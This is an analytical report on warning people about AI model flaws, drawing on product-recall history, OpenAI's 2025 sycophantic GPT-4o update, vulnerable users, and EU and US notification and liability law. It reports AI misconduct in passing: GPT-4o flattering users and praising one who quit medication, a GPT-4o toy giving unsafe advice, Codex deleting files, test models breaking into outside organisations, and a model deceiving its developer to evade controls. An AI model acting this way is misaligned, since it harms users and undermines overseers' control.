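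If a company recalls 1,000 pushchairs and fixes all 600 that are still in warehouses but only 50 of the 400 that families have bought, it has fixed 65% overall, but only one in eight of those families has a safe pushchair. Kids In Danger's *New KID Report and Consumer Survey Reveal Need for Improvements* (2024) found that companies had successfully recalled an average of only 22% of the children's products in consumers' hands. The campaign group had enough information to judge only about a third of the recalls in its sample, so the true average could be quite different. Parents who didn't take part in recalls mostly cited the time and effort involved.

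A low correction rate doesn't always mean people are in danger. Some will have thrown the product away or stopped using it without telling anyone. In 32 recalls that CPSC staff examined, about 25% of the people thought to be using the product contacted the company, but the staff believed correction rates probably understated how well the notices had worked. GAO, the US congressional watchdog, has also criticised CPSC for relying on the correction rate alone. Similarly, a user who reads a notice about a model flaw and deletes the app has done enough, although the lab may count them as never having responded.

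Williams reports that recalls work best when companies contact buyers directly. Most toaster makers can't do this because they don't know who bought their toasters. An AI lab can contact the users of its own app, so it has less excuse for relying on a press release.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI had that advantage in April 2025, when it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

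OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. In one widely shared exchange, a user described giving up medication and leaving their family because of radio signals coming through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for it. Some of these exchanges may have been tests by people who had already noticed the flattery, but anyone could have received a similar reply.

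OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked useful, had together caused the problem. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

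#### How users found out

The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. OpenAI had expected people to find the update fairly subtle, so it hadn't drawn attention to the change in behaviour, and its release notes contained little detail. Users worked out that something was wrong from the replies they got and from examples other people posted.

On Sunday 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that recent updates had made the model's personality annoying and too sycophantic, and promised fixes. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began the rollback. It published its first explanation late on Tuesday 29 April, after widespread complaints, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and had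 already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI published the fuller account on Friday 2 May.

A person who didn't follow technology news could easily have used the flattering version all weekend, gone back to the old one on Tuesday and never learned that anything had happened.

#### What OpenAI told them

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI was candid about the failed tests and admitted "communication errors". It wrote that it should have announced the update and explained it better in the release notes. It promised to tell users about even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models and about the known limitations of each update.

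Those promises would help someone who wonders why ChatGPT suddenly sounds different, but not someone who has already taken its bad advice. The account doesn't mention contacting anyone who had received a harmful reply, and it gives no guidance to people who had acted on one. OpenAI treated the rollback as the remedy, but a rollback wouldn't get someone who had stopped their medication on ChatGPT's advice to start taking it again.

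If OpenAI had written to all 500 million ChatGPT users and each had spent ten seconds reading the message, they would have spent about 1.4 million hours in total, and most would have learned only that ChatGPT had been too kind about something minor, such as a poem. A better choice would have been a short notice in the app for people who had discussed health, money or a relationship during the affected days: "From 24 to 29 April, ChatGPT was too quick to agree with people. If it encouraged you to make a big decision, talk to someone you trust before you go further. If you stopped taking a medicine, call your doctor or pharmacist today."

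Finding those people would have meant searching private conversations, and some users would object to that more than to the flattery. The automated searches that OpenAI now runs on past chats could probably find many of them after a similar flaw today. A lab that decides not to search could show the notice to everyone who opens a conversation from the affected days.

Some users might not welcome a warning that their chatbot flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers as better. The people this flaw harms may therefore be the least likely to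 notice it or complain, so a lab that waits for complaints would hear mostly from people who recognized the flattery.

### Users who are hard to warn

#### People in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the rate for psychosis or mania was the same that April, about 350,000 of the 500 million users would have shown possible signs. OpenAI stressed that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, so this is only a rough estimate.

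A targeted notice could terrify someone who already believes that people are watching them and who learns from it that a company has picked out their conversations. A lab could instead show the same calm message to everyone who used the feature, with a link to a person they can talk to. This interrupts more people, but nobody has to wonder why they were chosen. Psychiatrists should help write the message, and the lab should test it with people who have recovered from a similar crisis.

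#### Children

A child may use a parent's account or give a false age to open their own. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology, 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, a chatbot designed for personal conversation. Many parents wouldn't know which one their child had used, so they couldn't tell whether a warning in the news was relevant.

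Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, and it can alert parents to possible signs of self-harm. A lab could use the same link to notify parents about flaws. The notice should describe the flaw without revealing what the teenager wrote, because a teenager who had asked about sex or depression might otherwise stop asking anyone. The teenager also needs a notice they can understand, since the parent may not read theirs for days.

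#### People attached to a model

When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight. GPT-4o also had devoted users, even after the flattery episode. OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many people objected. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

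To users who are attached to a model, "switch to another model" may sound like being told to leave a friend. Some will look for ways to keep the old version, including copies that nobody maintains. They may be more likely to follow a smaller request, such as to talk to another person before making a decision about money or medicine. If the lab has to withdraw the model, it can tell users the date in advance, let them save their conversations and explain what will be different.

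#### Speakers of other languages

One carmaker in the Takata recall sent postcards in Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English, and repairs increased afterwards. Labs can choose the language more precisely, because they can see which language each person uses with the chatbot. That language may differ from the phone's language setting.

A user's risk can also depend on their language. Larkfield's hypothetical flaw affects decimal commas, which are common in German and Spanish but rare in English, so a notice sent first in English would first reach people who are less likely to be affected. Much of the evidence in this section is also limited to English, the only language in which Felt and colleagues tested their warnings.

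#### People who don't know what is inside

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, had told the group's testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual fetishes. The bear used GPT-4o by default. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy suspended sales but resumed them later that month.

A parent who read about a flaw in GPT-4o would have had no reason to connect it to FoloToy's teddy bear, so the notice has to name the toy and come from FoloToy or the shop that sold it. The bear has no screen, so a family that never registered it might hear about the flaw only through the news. FoloToy could print the name of a support page on the bear's label and keep a dated list there of the models each toy has used. It could also have the bear play a recorded message asking an adult to visit that page. The message would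 reach any family whose bear was still switched on and online.

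## What the law requires labs to tell deployers and users

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring AI labs to warn people about every flaw they find in a model. Labs have narrower duties that depend on the type of product, the size of the model or the harm already done, and most of them might not cover a flaw as serious as Larkfield's misread doses.

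### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "deployer" more narrowly than the preceding sections do, as an organisation or professional that uses an AI system in its work. A "provider" develops a model or system and markets it under its own name. Larkfield would be the provider of a model, the company behind Dosebook would be the provider of a system built on it, and a clinic that used Dosebook would be a deployer. A patient using the app at home would be neither a provider nor a deployer.

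Under Article 53, Larkfield must give Dosebook and other companies that plan to build on its general-purpose model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep that documentation up to date. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, though models on the market by then have until August 2027. A newly found flaw is arguably a limitation that belongs in the documentation. But the Act sets no deadline for adding it and doesn't require the lab to alert anyone, so Larkfield might comply by changing one line in a long document. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

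The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance, goes slightly further. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to answer a downstream company's reasonable request for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. This only helps companies that already suspect a problem and ask about it.

For models with systemic risk, labs must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, and sometimes to national authorities. Article 55 requires them to do this "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code's deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's reporting commitment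 requires labs to tell deployers or users. If Larkfield found its flaw before any patient came to harm, it would have no incident to report.

The Act's strongest downstream duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as a safety component of a medical device. If such a system breaks the Act's requirements, its provider must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it under Article 20, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

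That duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. The amendment kept that article's start date of August 2026 but postponed the classification rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably won't apply in practice until those rules do.

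The amendment also requires a provider to tell another company about "known limitations and failure modes" if that company turns the provider's system into a high-risk one. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, which a lab could do with a sentence in its terms.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that providers should correct reported ways around those safeguards, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. The ban can therefore require a lab to fix a jailbreak, but it does not require the lab to announce it.

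### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) comes closer to requiring a warning. It covers "products with digital elements", which range from routers to phone apps. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send a first alert within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller account within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix being ready for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

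According to the law firm Freshfields, manufacturers must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the problem and how to reduce its impact. Pearl Cohen, another law firm, attributes this duty to Article 14(8). The article sets no deadline in hours for telling users, but if the manufacturer takes too long, the response team may tell them itself.

These reporting duties also cover products already on the market before the Act's main requirements take effect in December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that manufacturers must keep reporting even after they stop supporting a product, and that a customer complaint or a news report can start the reporting period.

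#### Models that run online

The CRA usually does not cover models that people use only online, such as through a website chatbot or an API. According to Commission guidance from July 2026, summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a software product must reach users in a form they can operate on their own side, usually by downloading or installing it.

Remote computing does count when an installed product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions* gives the example of a mobile app that depends on its maker's own API. The Act would probably cover both OpenAI's Codex app and the OpenAI servers it depends on. Dosebook's phone app would be a product too, but it uses Larkfield's model, so the Act probably wouldn't treat the model as part of the app. The guidance isn't binding, and courts may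 interpret the Act differently.

Many model flaws also fall outside the Act because no attacker is involved. A misread dose, for example, is an ordinary error. But if criminals hid instructions in web pages that made an installed agent send them passwords, its developer would probably have to tell regulators and users. The Codex deletions are harder to classify. They began before the reporting duty took effect, and no attacker exploited them, but a regulator might treat a similar case today as a severe incident because the product failed to protect important data.

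Developers who give away open-source software usually don't count as manufacturers under the Act, but they may if they use it to sell something else. Many people who publish open-weight models could therefore have no duty to warn anyone.

### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

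The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by the theft or alteration of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons assistance or an autonomous cyberattack. The only incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon therefore isn't reportable until someone uses them and causes harm.

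New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the same definition but gives developers 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has happened or have good reason to believe one has. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sends these reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger as California. The insurance publisher IRMI explains that only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so a deployer that wasn't warned couldn't sue under it.

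The reporting rules in California and New York don't require a developer to tell deployers or users, and both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California will publish anonymous, combined figures every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A deployer couldn't tell from these figures whether the model it deployed was involved. Both laws ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

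The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework by 1 August for labs to work with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing (Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Officials had reportedly settled an outline by 3 August (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about vulnerabilities and patches, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* also describes as voluntary.

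#### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A lab would be taking an obvious legal risk if it advertised that its agent always asks before deleting files while knowing that the agent sometimes doesn't.

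Silence about a flaw is harder to challenge as deception than a misleading statement. International Harvester's tractors could spray hot fuel at the driver if the fuel cap came loose, and in 1984 the FTC found that the company's failure to warn owners adequately was unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Failing to disclose some model flaws could meet that test. But the FTC usually acts long after the event, and its general powers set no deadline for warning anyone.

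### Do regulators hear more than the people at risk?

| Rule | Report to an authority | Notice to people downstream | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | On request | Documentation for companies building on the model; no alert | In force |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | None required | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually within 15 days for a serious incident | Distributors and organisations using a system that breaks the rules | Main duties start December 2027 or August 2028 |
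| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Affected users, sometimes all users; no fixed number of hours | In force |
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None required | In force |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | None required | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | None required | In force |

Urgent reports to regulators are due within hours or days, but the only rule already in force that requires an alert to users sets no fixed deadline. Regulators don't have to pass on most of what they learn. California can send its reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't mention deployers.

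Some of this secrecy is sensible, but a regulator could require a lab to send deployers a separate notice with the affected version, the dates and the remedy.

Older product laws protect users better. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires a company recalling a dangerous consumer product to contact every affected customer it can identify. The recall notice can't play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by mentioning that nobody has reported an accident. Larkfield's first draft would probably break that rule with both "abundance of caution" and "no evidence" of harm. The regulation covers goods such as FoloToy's talking bear, but it is less clear whether it covers software sold by itself. If Dosebook counted as a medical device, separate EU rules would require its maker to send users a safety notice when correcting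 a dangerous fault.

### Liability for failing to warn

Even where no statute requires a warning, a court may later decide that a company should have given one. In many US states, a seller can be liable for failing to warn customers about a danger it discovered after the sale. An influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), says that a reasonable seller would give such a warning if:

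- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know about the risk;
- it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This is close to the rule for deciding whether a warning is worth the burden of giving it, but it also considers whether recipients can act on the warning. A lab with account records and a console would find it hard to argue that it couldn't reach its direct customers. The developer of a downloaded model could make that argument much more convincingly.

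*Comstock v. General Motors*, a 1959 Michigan case, shows the danger of warning only intermediaries. General Motors found that the brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars when they came in, but didn't tell the owners. One owner's brakes failed, and a mechanic was badly injured when a colleague at the garage forgot about the fault and drove the car. The court held that the company should have warned owners as soon as it discovered the defect. A lab that told deployers about a dangerous flaw, but not users, might face a similar argument. It could reply that deployers were the right people to warn users, much as US courts usually let drug companies warn patients through their doctors.

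American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over alleged defects in its app's design. The phrase "after the sale" also fits hosted models poorly, because the lab supplies the model again with every request. A lab that keeps serving a pinned version it knows is dangerous may have trouble arguing that the sale happened before it learned of the danger.

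#### The new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product whether it runs on someone's device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Claims can cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A Codex user could claim for lost family photos, but a company couldn't claim under it for its production database.

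A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise later from software or updates under its control, including the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a patient might be able to sue both Larkfield and Dosebook. The directive excludes free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

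The directive creates no general duty to warn, and a warning doesn't make a defective product legally safe. A warning can still reduce what a company pays in compensation, because fewer people get hurt and a court may award less to someone who carelessly ignored it.

### Whether liability makes notices less candid

Lawyers have good reason to dislike a notice that begins "our model can read 2,5 mg as 25 mg", because injured people can use it to work out whom to sue and can quote it in court. A company can respond by making its notices vaguer, or by discouraging staff from writing down what they have found. General Motors took the second approach in a 2008 training presentation, telling employees to avoid words such as "defect" and suggesting "does not perform to design" instead.

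Staying silent about a flaw can be much more expensive than warning users. Some General Motors staff had known for about a decade of problems with an ignition switch that could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags, but the company began recalling the cars only in 2014. Its compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths. In 2015, the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding the defect.

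But a lab is held liable for staying silent only if someone finds out. Suppose a candid notice would lead to $2 million in claims, while silence would let the flaw hurt more people and cost the lab $10 million if anyone traced the harm to the lab. Silence costs the lab less, on average, if the chance of discovery is below 20%. Investigators could take out and test a faulty car part, so discovery was likely. They may be much less likely to trace harm to a model's wrong answer if the lab has since changed the model.

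The new EU directive makes it harder to hide a flaw once someone suspects the model. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product defective if the company refuses.

Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether admitting errors reduces legal claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, though other changes may have contributed. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) found that state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence didn't generally reduce malpractice claims. A lab might therefore gain more from offering people help than from apologising.

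Governments have tried to make reporting legally safer for companies. According to act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Under the CRA, notifying authorities doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. Under a memo by New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer can explain the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident with a model that someone else modified. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, see this as an attempt to reduce the threat of liability.

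These protections cover reports to authorities, so they may widen the gap between what regulators and users are told. Notices to users have some protection in US federal courts, where lawyers generally can't use a later warning to prove that the company was at fault earlier, though they can use it for other purposes. I think legislators should protect notices to users as well, while leaving the lab liable for the harm the flaw causes.

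### What contracts promise

Deployers can ask labs to promise the notice that the law doesn't guarantee. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 did not appear to include a general promise to tell customers about newly discovered model flaws. Both companies also offered their services largely "as is", made customers responsible for checking outputs and capped most liability at the previous 12 months' fees.

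Contracts usually promise notice of a data breach, because EU privacy law requires companies that handle personal data for a client to tell the client about breaches without undue delay. That duty covers stolen chats but not a model that misreads drug doses. Banks have more protection. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for technology that supports a bank's important functions to include the supplier's reporting duties. The supplier must report any development that could materially affect its ability to provide the service as agreed, which could include a serious model flaw.

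After Anthropic's test models broke into outside organisations, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's systems and reach their own. A contract wouldn't have helped victims that had no relationship with the lab. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommended that companies check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model, and that they check their own promises to customers before switching to a replacement.

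A useful contract clause would require the lab to tell the deployer's named security contact within 24 hours of confirming a flaw that the deployer has to act on. The notice would give the affected versions, the dates and the remedy, and the deployer could pass it on to its users despite any confidentiality terms. If the deployer buys the model through a cloud provider, that provider needs the same clause in its contract with the lab, or it may have nothing to forward. A large bank can negotiate such a clause, but a start-up that accepts the standard terms with a click would get it only if the lab offered it to everyone.
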